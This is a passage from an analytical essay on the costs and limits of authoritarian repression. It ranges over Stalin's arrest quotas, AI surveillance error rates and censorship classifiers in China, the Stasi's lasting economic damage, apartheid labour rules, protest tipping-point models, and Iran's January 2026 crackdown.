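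However, in the version of the model with random arrests, the share of prisoners convicted can never exceed half. A rate of 85 per cent suggests that the police had largely stopped trying to separate the guilty from the innocent. Local officers asked for higher quotas because they feared that leniency would make them look like enemies. They also tortured prisoners into naming accomplices. One interrogation in Novosibirsk produced five more suspects and two witnesses, and if each new suspect named five others, the third round would produce 125. The number of victims could grow this way without anyone calculating how many were needed to prevent a revolt.

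Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't explain why the mass operations exceeded the original quota by so much. They argue that Stalin remained in control, citing the single order with which he ended the operations in November 1938. That order shows he could stop the killing, but it doesn't explain how he decided when it had gone far enough.

The claim that the police had excellent information in the national operations is also doubtful. Soviet passports recorded nationality, which made Poles easy to find, but being Polish was poor evidence of being a spy. The police did not always get nationality right either. In the Perm region they arrested 4,142 people in the German operation, and only 390 later proved to be German.

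### One threat in ten thousand

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that a ruler who used software instead of officers like Yezhov's would still face a "calibration dilemma". Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold above which it flags a person. With a low threshold, the system flags many harmless people (false positives), but raising the threshold makes it miss more real threats (false negatives).

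The problem is severe because real threats are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat, so a city of a million people contains 100. A test that is 99 per cent accurate for both threats and harmless people catches 99 of the 100. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900, or 9,999 harmless people. Only about 1 per cent of the people flagged are real threats, which is lower than even Stalin's 5 per cent.

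Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. The first and last rows of this table use invented error rates.

| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | almost 100 | almost 0 | 49,995 |
| Middle | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| High | 70 | 30 | 1,000 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better technology cannot remove this problem, because no amount of computing power changes the arithmetic of rare events. But that arithmetic depends on the test's accuracy. A test that is 99.99 per cent accurate would catch nearly all 100 threats and flag about 100 harmless people.

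A ruler doesn't need such an accurate test if he can run two. Suppose he gives the 10,098 people flagged by the first test a second one, which is also 99 per cent accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's. About 98 real threats and 100 harmless people would remain. A third test of the same kind would leave about 97 threats and one harmless person, so the rarity of threats does not by itself make the problem insoluble.

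Independent tests are hard to find, though. A harmless woman who often phones an exiled cousin may look suspicious in her phone records, travel history and bank transfers, all because of that one relationship. If half of the 9,999 harmless people would fail any second test for reasons like this, about 5,050 would remain instead of 100. A human reviewer may not be independent either, because he has a strong reason to agree with the machine if he expects punishment for releasing a real threat.

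Opponents also adapt once they learn which words, routes or contacts attract attention, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. If this reduced the first test's detection rate from 99 to 50 per cent, the test would miss half the threats while still flagging 9,999 harmless people. The police can retrain the system, but they need recent examples of real opponents, and those who have adapted best are the hardest to find.

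The second check also takes officers' time. If an officer needs a week to check each person, the 10,098 cases would take about 200 officers a year. In a country of China's size, the first test would flag about 14 million people, and checking them would occupy about 280,000 officers for a year, or about a seventh of China's uniformed police. China could probably do this once a year, but doing it every month would take more officers than it has. A quicker second test would require fewer officers. A milder response would reduce the need for checking, because a ruler can tolerate many more mistakes if he only stops people from boarding a train than if he imprisons them.

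### China's health codes and the protests of 2022

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's policy during the covid pandemic. People had a health code on their phones, usually green, yellow or red, that could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or even leave home. The authorities set the system to catch as many infections as possible, so it also turned some healthy people's codes red. Those people often got no clear explanation and had no workable way to appeal.

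In 2022 a corruption scandal caused a run on rural banks in Henan province. Local officials reportedly turned depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. In October somebody on a bridge in Beijing hung banners that attacked the surveillance state and the "dictator". The following month, people in several cities demonstrated against lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government announced that it was greatly relaxing covid controls. Police then detained or pressured some of the protesters, and censors suppressed discussion of the protests.

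*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls this "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until its mistakes cause too much anger, then suddenly loosens it. The health codes show how false positives can accumulate into a political problem, but they were designed to detect infection. Officials also knew who the Henan depositors were and used the codes to stop them, so that case was not a prediction error. In December the government was also under economic strain, and it relaxed its health rules while tightening political control. The episode is therefore weak evidence that errors in detecting dissidents force a ruler to watch them less.

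Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing when they distinguish recognising a known suspect from picking out an unknown one among millions of people. Cameras can recognise known suspects fairly well. The economist Martin Beraja and his colleagues link Chinese police purchases of facial recognition to less dissent, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. But many of the protesters in November 2022 had presumably never been on a watch list. The movement had grown for months despite extensive online censorship and surveillance, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*.

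Anastasopoulos and Lian add that a surveillance system that works badly can still frighten people into obedience if they believe it detects everything. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The bluff saves the ruler money on surveillance, but the obedience it produces is another form of preference falsification. If people see the system fail, the ruler may lose their obedience and discover how unpopular he is at the same time.

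### Training a censor on frightened people's posts

Software that detects dissent has to learn from examples, and repression makes those examples scarce because censors delete critical posts and frightened people stop writing them. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

An earlier experiment shows that censorship does affect what software learns. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained one language program to learn word associations from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and another to learn them from the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two programs linked very different adjectives to subjects such as democracy, freedom and collective action.

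Yang then tested whether this makes censorship less accurate. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and scored them with a program that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. The more censorship and repression there already was, the less accurate the program became. The drop was larger during political crises, when a ruler most needs the program to work. Molly Roberts, a political scientist interviewed in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, explains that in a crisis people suddenly write things they had been afraid to say, which are unlike anything the program has processed before.

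Giving the program more data from censored sites hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which was not censored, made it significantly more accurate. A censor can therefore improve its software by using posts from countries where people can speak freely. This is only a partial remedy, because people inside China use coded language that may not appear abroad. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites research in which foreign data didn't fully make up for the missing domestic data.

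Yang's results come from one company's program, and Farrell was describing them in 2023. Today's large language models are trained on text from many countries, so they have some of the outside knowledge that helped in the experiment. They should also be better at interpreting a new pun or euphemism. This probably reduces the problem, although no model can learn about opinions that people have never expressed anywhere.

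Human censors can fill some of the gaps. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, describes a man who joked about Xi and "immortality" in a private message to a colleague on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The message vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it. Censors can block a phrase without thousands of old examples, but somebody first has to notice that it is sensitive, and blank sheets of paper gave them no phrase to block.

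## How surveillance and repression damage the economy

People who fear informers become careful about more than politics. A shopkeeper may refuse credit to anyone he hasn't known for years, and a scientist may keep an unorthodox idea to himself. This caution makes the country poorer even if the police never arrest either of them. The most detailed estimates of such losses come from East Germany.

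### From being watched to producing less

Trust matters to an economy because most business involves relying on somebody. A supplier delivers before the customer pays, and an employer can't watch his staff all day. Jacob and Tyrell (2010), in *The Legacy of Surveillance*, model cooperation as a venture that pays more when more people join, but fails if any of them cheats. If p is the chance that any one member cheats and n is the number of members, then in the simplest version of the model each member can expect

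n × (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5 per cent, the best size is about 19 members and each can expect 7.2, but if p rises to 10 per cent, the best size falls to about 9 and each can expect only 3.5. People who have learned to expect informers therefore deal with a small circle of relatives and friends. This gives them few chances to discover that strangers have become more trustworthy, so they can remain cautious after the secret police are gone.

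Starting a business takes this kind of trust and makes a person's wealth visible. Adam Smith, whom Jacob and Tyrell quote, observed that people who fear the violence of their superiors often bury or hide much of their capital.

Some people respond to repression by emigrating. About 2.7 million people, a fifth of the population, left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, according to Lichter and colleagues. After the government built the Berlin Wall, only about 0.1 per cent left each year. Many of the earlier emigrants wanted better pay as well as freedom, so repression can't account for all of them.

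A government can also waste the talent of people who stay. The Stasi kept suspected critics out of university and blocked their promotion, and their relatives often got into trouble too. Those places and promotions may have gone to less able people.

Ideas that people never voice are the hardest loss to measure. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes censorship as a tax on information. In 2013, for example, Peking University charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the Chinese internet and $14.50 for the whole internet. The paper also discusses experiments in which people became less motivated when they thought an observer was checking that they followed the rules, but more motivated when they thought the observer was there to help.

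Students at Chinese universities can report their professors through an app. Karpa and colleagues expect these universities to produce plenty of research but less original work. They haven't tested this, and a brief laboratory task is weak evidence about a scientist's whole career.

### Informers in neighbouring counties

Places with many informers may have been poor or distrustful to begin with. To address this problem, Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of Stasi district borders. East Germany's government made almost every other decision centrally, but each Stasi district office chose how to secure its territory, and some recruited far more informers than others. Neighbouring counties in different districts could therefore have similar economies and the same laws but different numbers of informers.

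Lichter and colleagues counted "operative" informers, who did the actual spying, between 1980 and 1988. They made up 0.38 per cent of the population in the average county, ranging from 0.12 per cent in the least watched to 1.03 per cent in the most watched. The standard deviation, which measures how much counties typically differ from the average, was 0.14 percentage points, or 1.4 informers per 1,000 people.

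The data on individuals come from a household survey that was extended to East Germany in June 1990. Lichter and colleagues assigned each person to the county where they had lived before the Wall fell and followed them until 2010, even if they moved.

Neighbouring counties still differ in some ways. One county may have had more informers because it had a troublesome church group, which could also have affected how people there behaved later. Lichter and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that affects the number of informers but should have no other effect on the outcome. Their instrument was the average share of informers in the other counties of the same district.

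Suppose two neighbouring counties have informer shares of 0.5 and 0.3 per cent, while the other counties in their districts average 0.45 and 0.35 per cent. The method uses only the part of the neighbours' gap that the district averages predict. The calculation therefore largely excludes extra informers sent to watch one church group.

The table shows the estimated effects of one standard deviation more informers, using the 2019 version of the paper.

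| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Cooperative behaviour | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
| Intending to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | 84 euros lower |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
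| Education | 0.28 years less |

The estimated income loss is a little over 5 per cent, with a margin of error from about 2 to 9 per cent. The published abstract from 2021 reports the same pattern of lower trust, income and self-employment, and higher unemployment.

A press release from the research institute ZEW, *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages*, also gives the figure of 84 euros a month. But it wrongly says that people from heavily watched counties spent five more days a month unemployed. An extra 1.4 per cent of the time is about five days a year.

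Two checks support the estimates. Within the pairs of neighbouring counties, the number of informers a county later had was unrelated to its unemployment, self-employment or voter turnout in the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed. The results also hardly changed after accounting for political arrests, which suggests that informers did harm even where the police arrested few people.

The district borders made only a modest difference to informer shares, though. Neighbouring counties in different districts had shares 0.149 percentage points apart on average, and neighbours in the same district were 0.121 points apart. The instrument still predicts informer numbers well enough by the usual statistical standard, but the results depend on fairly small differences between counties.

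It is also less clear *why* incomes fell. A year of education typically raises pay by about 10 per cent, so the lost education could explain half the loss of income. The loss of education was greatest among people born between 1960 and 1973. Lichter and colleagues think this suggests low trust was the cause, because people that young could still have gone back to study after 1990 if the Stasi had only kept them out. But this age group was also the one applying to universities in the 1980s, when the informers were counted, so exclusion by the Stasi may explain more than Lichter and colleagues allow.

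Another test suggests that trust is only part of the explanation. Among people who had answered all the questions about trust and politics, one standard deviation more informers was associated with about 5.7 per cent less income. Comparing people who gave similar answers reduced this to 4.2 per cent. Trust and political engagement therefore accounted for about a quarter of the lost income but more than half of the extra unemployment.

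### Why the estimates differ

*Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)* (D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber, 2022) used the same kind of border comparison but found no significant effect on household income, university-level education or trust. The study covered only heads of household, followed them until 2018 and didn't use the instrument. But Lichter and colleagues found lower incomes even without the instrument, so its absence can't explain the whole difference. The loss of income is therefore less certain than it looks from their results alone.

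D'Acunto and colleagues found that people from heavily watched counties behaved more cautiously with money. A one-standard-deviation increase in informers made a household 3.2 percentage points less likely to have a non-mortgage loan and 3.6 points more likely to hold fixed-interest savings. They attribute this caution to a lasting habit of conforming. Less borrowing could mean fewer new businesses, but some households may have avoided bad debts.

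The evidence on emigration after 1989 is even less settled. In 2016, Lichter and colleagues reported that surveillance had driven many people out of East Germany after reunification, but their 2019 version found no significant effect on whether people moved away. D'Acunto and colleagues found that heavily watched counties lost fewer people when the border opened. Surveillance may have made some people want to leave and others afraid of change, but none of these studies can separate the two effects.

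In earlier work, Jacob and Tyrell estimated how much surveillance contributed to the whole gap between East and West Germany. They attributed to it about 7 per cent of the gap in income per head (estimates range from 2 to 11 per cent) and 26 per cent of the gap in unemployment (11 to 36 per cent).

To reach these figures, they first estimated how much informers had reduced voter turnout, sports club membership and organ donation, which they used as signs of people's willingness to cooperate. They then estimated how much a loss of cooperation had reduced income and raised unemployment.

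This design is weaker because it compares counties all over East Germany and assumes that the Stasi didn't place its informers according to anything that would later affect the economy. Jacob and Tyrell tested this assumption by checking whether 25 county characteristics were related to the number of informers. Several were, including apartment blocks, hospital beds and dust pollution. Jacob and Tyrell argue that these characteristics have little to do with cooperation, but a county with heavy dust pollution probably had old factories that were likely to close after 1990.

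Such comparisons can be misleading. Across all counties in Lichter and colleagues' data, people who had lived among more informers trusted strangers slightly more. The relationship reversed only when Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties and adjusted for other differences between them.

Jacob and Tyrell also measured people living in each county in the 2000s, who weren't necessarily the people the Stasi had watched. The second step of their calculation used only 36 to 86 counties, and the instruments were weak for two of their three measures of cooperation.

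Lichter and colleagues roughly estimate that the Stasi accounts for up to about half of the East-West wage gap. The number of informers around the average East German was 2.84 standard deviations above zero. Multiplying this by the estimated effect of each standard deviation on income implies that wages would have been about 17 per cent higher without the Stasi, when the gap with the West was 39 per cent.

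Even the least watched county had informers, so this calculation extrapolates well beyond the data. The first few informers in a town might do most of the damage, or very little. Comparing neighbouring counties also misses any harm that surveillance did equally everywhere. Sebastian Siegloch, a co-author of the paper, says in ZEW's press release that the Stasi alone can't explain the gap, and mentions the agency that wound up East German state companies as another likely cause.

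### What the East German state lost

Nearly all these estimates describe the market economy that came after the Stasi. East Germany had guaranteed people jobs, set their wages and left little room for private business. A man too distrustful to open a shop in 1995 probably couldn't have opened one in 1985 either, so his distrust did the old regime little economic harm.

The mistrust already existed in 1990, when turnout was lower in heavily watched counties in both national elections. The first of these was held while East Germany still existed. The effects on income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s, so most of the economic loss that Lichter and colleagues measured came too late to weaken the government that caused it.

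Other losses would have hurt the regime immediately, such as the work of a gifted chemist whom the Stasi had kept out of university. The state owned most of the economy, so it bore more of this loss than a ruler who only collects taxes would. Nobody has measured how much output East Germany lost this way before 1989.

The Stasi also had some economic benefits. D'Acunto and colleagues cite research by Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, who found that its industrial espionage in West Germany substantially narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany. But a government could steal foreign designs without watching its own citizens.

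### Apartheid and the shortage of skills

In South Africa, repression was part of how the economy worked. Apartheid, the system of racial rule that the National Party introduced after 1948, kept black South Africans out of many skilled jobs and, unless they had permission, out of most towns. Police enforced this through the pass laws, which made black people carry documents showing where they could live and work. They arrested hundreds of thousands of people a year for breaking these laws.

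These rules suited white employers in mining and farming, who wanted many unskilled workers, because controls on movement made it harder for those workers to look for better pay. But manufacturers needed machine operators, technicians and clerks who would stay long enough to be worth training. The white population was too small to fill all these jobs, and the government had made the shortage of skilled workers worse by spending more than ten times as much on each white pupil as on each black pupil in the mid-1970s.

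The same rules could become more expensive as the economy shifted from mines and farms to factories and offices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rules save mines and farms 10 per worker but cost factories and offices 15 per worker because they can't hire the skills they need. If 80 of every 100 workers are in mines and farms, white employers as a whole gain 500. If only 50 are, they lose 250. Black workers lose in both cases, but they had no vote in national elections.

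The South African government relaxed many of the rules that business disliked. It legally recognised black trade unions in 1979, gradually removed the limits on black workers taking skilled jobs, and abolished the pass laws in 1986. That timing fits an economic explanation, but protest had also become harder to ignore. Tens of thousands of black workers went on strike in Durban in 1973, and the Soweto uprising followed in 1976.

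South Africa's economic growth fell from nearly 6 per cent a year in the 1960s to around 2 per cent in the 1980s. Apartheid was only one cause. The price of gold, the country's main export, fell sharply after 1980, and much of the world economy had slowed too.

Foreign pressure came fairly late. In 1985, with black townships in revolt, foreign banks refused to renew their loans and the government stopped repaying much of its debt. The United States imposed broad sanctions the following year. The labour reforms had begun well before then, so sanctions can't have started them. But the banks refused largely because of the unrest, and their refusal made it far more expensive to keep governing by force.

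The government dropped the costly labour rules years before it gave up its monopoly of power. In 1986 it abolished the pass laws, but it also declared a national state of emergency and detained thousands of opponents. It did not legalise the African National Congress, the main opposition movement, until 1990, after years of protest and financial isolation. By then communist governments were collapsing in Eastern Europe, which made the movement's Soviet backing look less dangerous to white voters.

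The skills shortage convincingly explains why apartheid's labour controls weakened. By itself, though, it does not explain the end of white rule well, because a government can let black workers train as electricians without letting them vote. Protest seems to have been the most important other cause, since it raised the cost of policing and helped bring about the financial crisis.

### When the police are a good customer

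Surveillance can also help some companies innovate. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied facial recognition in China, where the police are a major customer. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these contracts, 28,023 were between public security agencies and companies that make facial recognition software. One city's police ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

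Local police bought more facial recognition software and high-resolution cameras after unrest, and their software purchases rose most in the following quarter. Agencies that had bought more of the software later hired fewer police officers, and a larger share of the people they hired had desk jobs.

Finding out whether the software reduced unrest was harder, because places that expect trouble have the most reason to buy it. Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually encouraged unrest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition for the police than in places that had bought less. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably isn't due to these places being richer or more modern.

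The software companies benefited too. Beraja and colleagues found that two years after a company won its first police contract in a place with recent above-average unrest, it had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting, and there was no sign that companies without contracts were harmed.

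One reason is that police contracts can give companies data as well as money. Companies train facial-recognition software on large numbers of images, and they can use what they learn from police cameras in products for banks or shops. Karpa and colleagues describe such data as a government subsidy.

The result is good evidence against the idea that repression always holds back innovation. But Beraja and colleagues counted new products and major upgrades, which doesn't show how much they were worth. They also studied an industry whose product the police want. A drug company gains nothing from surveillance images, and it may still lose scientists who want to work somewhere freer. The study can't show whether surveillance makes China as a whole more innovative, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that it does.

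Even within artificial intelligence, the political control that gives camera companies plenty of data can leave other companies short of it. Karpa and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese developers of self-driving cars, robots and speech recognition often have worse data than their Western competitors, because local officials fear getting into trouble for sharing it.

In 2021, Karpa and colleagues expected China to keep lagging in the quality of its AI research for some time, but to have an advantage in work that depends on a lot of data. Of the 20 institutions that published the most AI papers between 2015 and 2019, 13 were Chinese, but only one Chinese institution was among the top 20 for papers in leading scientific journals. Chinese companies have since come within months of the best American models, so while censorship may still deprive them of good ideas, it hasn't kept them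 far behind.

### How large the loss is, and who bears it

The Stasi's own staff and equipment probably took about 2 per cent of East Germany's output. Jacob and Tyrell estimate the later damage at 298 euros per person a year, or about 2 per cent of disposable income in the East at the time. Lichter and colleagues' calculation gives 17 per cent, more than eight times the direct cost, but the margin of error in their income estimate alone allows anything from about 5 to 30 per cent. D'Acunto and colleagues' results suggest that the loss could be much smaller.

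The indirect cost is probably at least as large as the direct cost, since even the lower of the two national estimates makes them about equal. The higher estimate is possible, but it depends on imagining a county with no informers, and none existed.

On the lower estimate, a ruler who took a third of national income in tax would lose revenue equal to 0.7 per cent of output, much less than he was already spending on the secret police. On the higher estimate, he would lose 5.7 per cent, nearly three times that spending. Whether the damage gave him a good reason to cut back therefore depends on which estimate is right, and he would have known even less about that than economists do now.

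In East Germany, most of the measured loss fell on people the Stasi had watched, who earned less and spent more time out of work after the Stasi was gone. West Germans paid some of it too. Under one agreement, they were due to send 156.5 billion euros to the East by 2019, though surveillance was only one reason the East needed the money. In South Africa, apartheid had harmed black workers for decades before the government began to change the labour rules. It did so when white employers, whose taxes and votes it needed, were also losing money.

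## When repression prevents revolt and when it provokes it

Economic damage from repression builds up over years, but a revolt can remove a ruler within weeks. Whether he can sustain repression therefore depends partly on how much force he needs to prevent a revolt.

### Why a feared threat is cheap

A threat of arrest costs a ruler little when everyone believes it. Suppose 10,000 people in a city would like to protest and the police can arrest 500 people a day. Each values taking part at 10 and being arrested at minus 100, so he protests only if he thinks the chance of arrest is below 10 per cent. If each expects only 100 others to join him, he expects the police to arrest them all, so everyone stays at home. The police arrest nobody, and the ruler pays only to keep them ready.

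A calm country can therefore be very repressive. Anyone who judged it by the number of arrests would think it freer than a country where the police arrest protesters every week.

The calm depends on what people expect of each other. If the police can make K arrests, an arrest costs a protester P and taking part is worth b to him, protesting becomes worthwhile once the crowd is larger than

n = K × P / b

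In the example this is 5,000. If people expect a larger crowd than that, all 10,000 want to go, and at least 9,500 of them get home safely. Turnout can therefore depend on how large a crowd people expect, even when the police and the grievances are the same.

The ruler can raise the tipping point to 10,000 by doubling either the number of arrests the police can make or the penalty. Longer sentences and live ammunition are usually cheaper than more police, which helps explain why rulers use them. But if the harsher penalty makes people so angry that protesting becomes worth 20 to them, the tipping point falls back to 5,000. Much of the disagreement about whether repression works is about whether it adds more to fear or to anger.

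### How a calm country tips

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a small change can decide whether a crowd protests. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, one will protest alone. The second will join if one other person is protesting, the third if two are, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first person starts, the second joins him, and soon all 100 are in the street. But if the police frighten the second person so that he waits for two others, the first protests alone, even though the group is almost as discontented as before.

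Frightening one person can keep 99 others from protesting, so preventive repression can take very little effort. But the police have to know whom to frighten, and people hide how close they are to acting. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part.

The security forces let the Leipzig march of 9 October 1989 pass. More than 100,000 people marched there a week later, and over 200,000 the week after that. Each march that ended peacefully made the next one look safer. A ruler who wants to stop this process can make concessions or, if his soldiers obey, suddenly make protest far more dangerous.

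### What secret police do to protest and violence

If secret police deter people from protesting, countries that have them should see less protest. Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024), in *Preventing Dissent*, tested this on 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010. They compared years in which a country had a secret police force with years in which it didn't, after allowing for worldwide trends. Protest was 0.27 points lower in the years with secret police, on a scale that combines eight databases. That difference is larger than the fall in protest in South Africa after the 1994 elections that ended white rule.

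The estimate was less precise when the comparison included only years under the same regime, so much of the evidence comes from changes of regime. A new government that abolishes the secret police may relax other controls at the same time.

In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about communist Poland. They studied 297 municipalities in Upper Silesia, an industrial region in the south, and counted 276 strikes linked to the independent trade union Solidarity between 1980 and 1986. Each additional secret police officer in a municipality was associated with 0.16 standard deviations more strikes, after accounting for permanent differences between municipalities and for national trends.

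The police may have sent officers where they expected trouble, so Hager and Krakowski used the secret police's recruitment of Catholic priests in the early years of communist rule. Priests who became informers helped to recruit others, so the police network grew where they served. The Church, which opposed the recruitment, had decided where to post the priests, so their locations should have had little to do with local unrest.

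Without other adjustments, this method gave an effect of 0.18 standard deviations per officer. Hager and Krakowski first reported that adjusting for wealth, population and other local differences reduced it to 0.15. In 2024 they corrected a mistake in that calculation, and the effect fell to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Larger towns probably had both more officers and more strikes. Hager and Krakowski point out that the corrected analysis covers few places and that they have other evidence, but the claim that surveillance *caused* the strikes is now much weaker.

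They also collected 62 testimonies from dissidents, in which anger was the emotion most closely linked to surveillance. Some dissidents also resisted openly to prove that they weren't informers. One went on a public hunger strike in response to such suspicions. These accounts show that surveillance can provoke people, but they come from people whom fear didn't stop.

A second result held after the correction. Places with more officers had less "sabotage", which Hager and Krakowski measured by how little people produced on supposedly voluntary working Saturdays. They suggest this was because dissident groups told members not to give the government an excuse to intervene. But the data on Saturday work end in 1979, a year before Solidarity was founded, so fear of the officers seems a better explanation.

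Secret police may also make a government more violent. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, compared non-democratic countries between 1950 and 2018. Those with secret police scored 0.35 to 0.49 points lower (almost half a standard deviation) on a scale of respect for people's physical safety. However, the link appeared only when the secret police were in their first three years or competed with at least two other armed forces outside the regular army.

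Mehrl and Choulis argue that a new secret police force has to hurt people to build a reputation, and can later rely on that reputation. A force with rivals has to keep finding enemies to justify its budget. If they are right, much of the violence a ruler uses to deter opponents comes soon after he creates the force. But violence may also appear to fall as a force ages because governments create secret police during violent periods that would have ended anyway, or because experienced forces are better at hiding what they do.

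### Violence the public never hears about

A ruler can benefit from hiding repression, because people who see the police attack a movement learn that there is one to join. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2026) models this. Activists first decide whether to organise. If they do, the government can give in, repress them openly or pay extra to repress them secretly. When the public sees neither concessions nor repression, it can't tell whether the activists never organised or were secretly repressed. The public then decides whether to protest, and a protest can succeed only if activists have organised and the government hasn't given in.

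The public also doesn't know whether the activists' success would help or harm it. The government loses more by giving in to activists whose success would harm the public, so it represses them openly more often. People who see open repression therefore think somewhat worse of its victims.

Let γ be the chance that activists organise and h the chance that the government hides its response. Let q be the chance that the activists' success would help the public, and κ how often the government openly represses helpful activists compared with harmful ones. Then

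hidden repression = γ × h

visible repression = γ × (1 − h) × (1 − q + κq)

Suppose 100 groups have a grievance, 50 of them organise, q is 60 per cent and κ is one half. The table shows what happens if hiding repression becomes easier. It holds the number of groups that organise fixed, although in the full model this would also change.

| Chance that the government hides its response | Hidden repression | Visible repression | Total repression | Concessions |
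|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 28 | 38 | 12 |
| 60% | 30 | 14 | 44 | 6 |

An observer who counted only visible cases would report that repression had halved when it had increased. A foreign government that rewarded this apparent improvement would be rewarding the regime for hiding its repression better.

Even the total leaves out the 50 groups that never organised. Titova and colleagues count these groups too, because they assume all of them would have organised if punishment had been negligible. In the first row, repression then affects 88 of the 100 groups, though the public sees only 28 cases.

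Brazil's military dictatorship provides limited evidence that governments may substitute secret repression for open repression. Between 1964 and 1979, in years when the government secretly killed more opponents, it openly banned a smaller share of the Brazilian books submitted to its censors. The correlation was −0.45, but it is based on only 16 years of data. The army had also destroyed most armed opposition groups by the mid-1970s, so killings may have fallen because there were fewer people left to target.

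Titova and colleagues also estimate total repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025, using visible incidents and opinion polls. Their index is

R = 1 − V × (q − q′) / (1 − q)

where V is the share of days with visible repression, and q and q′ are the opposition's approval ratings before and after people see it. Visible repression rose over the period, but the index stayed close to its maximum of 1 throughout. They infer that Russia had been hiding more of its repression before it invaded Ukraine.

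The formula almost guarantees such a result. If approval falls from 30 to 28 per cent in a month with visible repression on 40 per cent of days, R is 0.99. In a month with no visible repression, R is exactly 1. A free country would also score 1, because the model assumes that the government represses. Titova and colleagues present the Russian figures only to demonstrate the method. Their warning about counting visible abuse is convincing, but the index does not yet solve the problem.

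### Iran in January 2026

In Iran, the threat of repression failed to deter people, and the government restored that threat by killing thousands. Security forces had already killed hundreds while suppressing protests in 2022, according to AFP's *Amnesty says Iran committed 'crimes against humanity' in crackdown on 2022 protests* (2026). The authorities then installed street cameras to identify women who broke the headscarf rules, but many women continued to defy the rules.

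New protests over poor economic conditions began in Tehran's bazaar on 28 December 2025. Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* (2026) records that they spread to all 31 provinces and about 190 cities. Security forces killed at least 11 protesters on 3 January, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), but the protests kept growing. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* reports that millions took part and calls the protests the largest since the 1979 revolution. Although cameras can identify people in a crowd that size, the police still have to catch them.

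On 8 and 9 January, security forces fired on crowds across Iran. Amnesty International's *Right to Protest* (2026) cites videos and witnesses showing that they used rifles and shotguns from streets and rooftops, often aiming at people's heads and torsos. Iran Human Rights later published a list of more than 4,200 dead. Of those whose date of death it knew, 91 per cent had died on those two days, according to Gooya News (2026, in Persian). The UK Home Office's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) cites a count of 42,324 arrests by 28 January.

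Nobody knows the full death toll. The government acknowledged 3,117 deaths and said most of the dead were members of the security forces or bystanders, according to The New Arab. In February, HRANA, a human rights news agency based in the United States, published the names of 7,007 people killed, according to AvaToday's *HRANA publishes the names of more than seven thousand people killed* (2026). The Jerusalem Post described a hospital-based count of 30,304. Iran International, a television channel that broadcasts from abroad, put the toll at more than 36,500, according to Prothom Alo's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000*.

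The named lists are the strongest evidence, and they indicate a toll well above the government's figure. They are probably incomplete, because the government cut communications and pressured families. The figures above 30,000 could be right, but they depend on documents and sources that outsiders have not been able to check.

By late January the protests appeared to have petered out, according to Sylhet Mirror's *Iran says 3,117 killed during protests*. If two million people had taken part, even the highest toll would mean that fewer than 2 in 100 died. That was probably enough to stop the protests because people fear death far more than arrest, and because the killing was concentrated in two days. The internet shutdown also made it hard for people to know whether others would come out again, and crowds form only when people expect others to join.

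Iran's government warned people that protesting was dangerous but hid the scale of the danger. An officer of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Islamic system, said on state television that people who went into the streets should not complain if a bullet hit them. In Titova and colleagues' model, a government must choose between open and secret repression, but Iran's leaders combined them.

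On 28 February, American and Israeli airstrikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The war makes it impossible to tell how long the January killings alone would have kept people at home. The Islamic Republic survived Khamenei's death. In November it was still executing people over the protests, and at least 121 of those arrested had received death sentences, according to Rad (2026), in *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount*.

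### How long autocracies last

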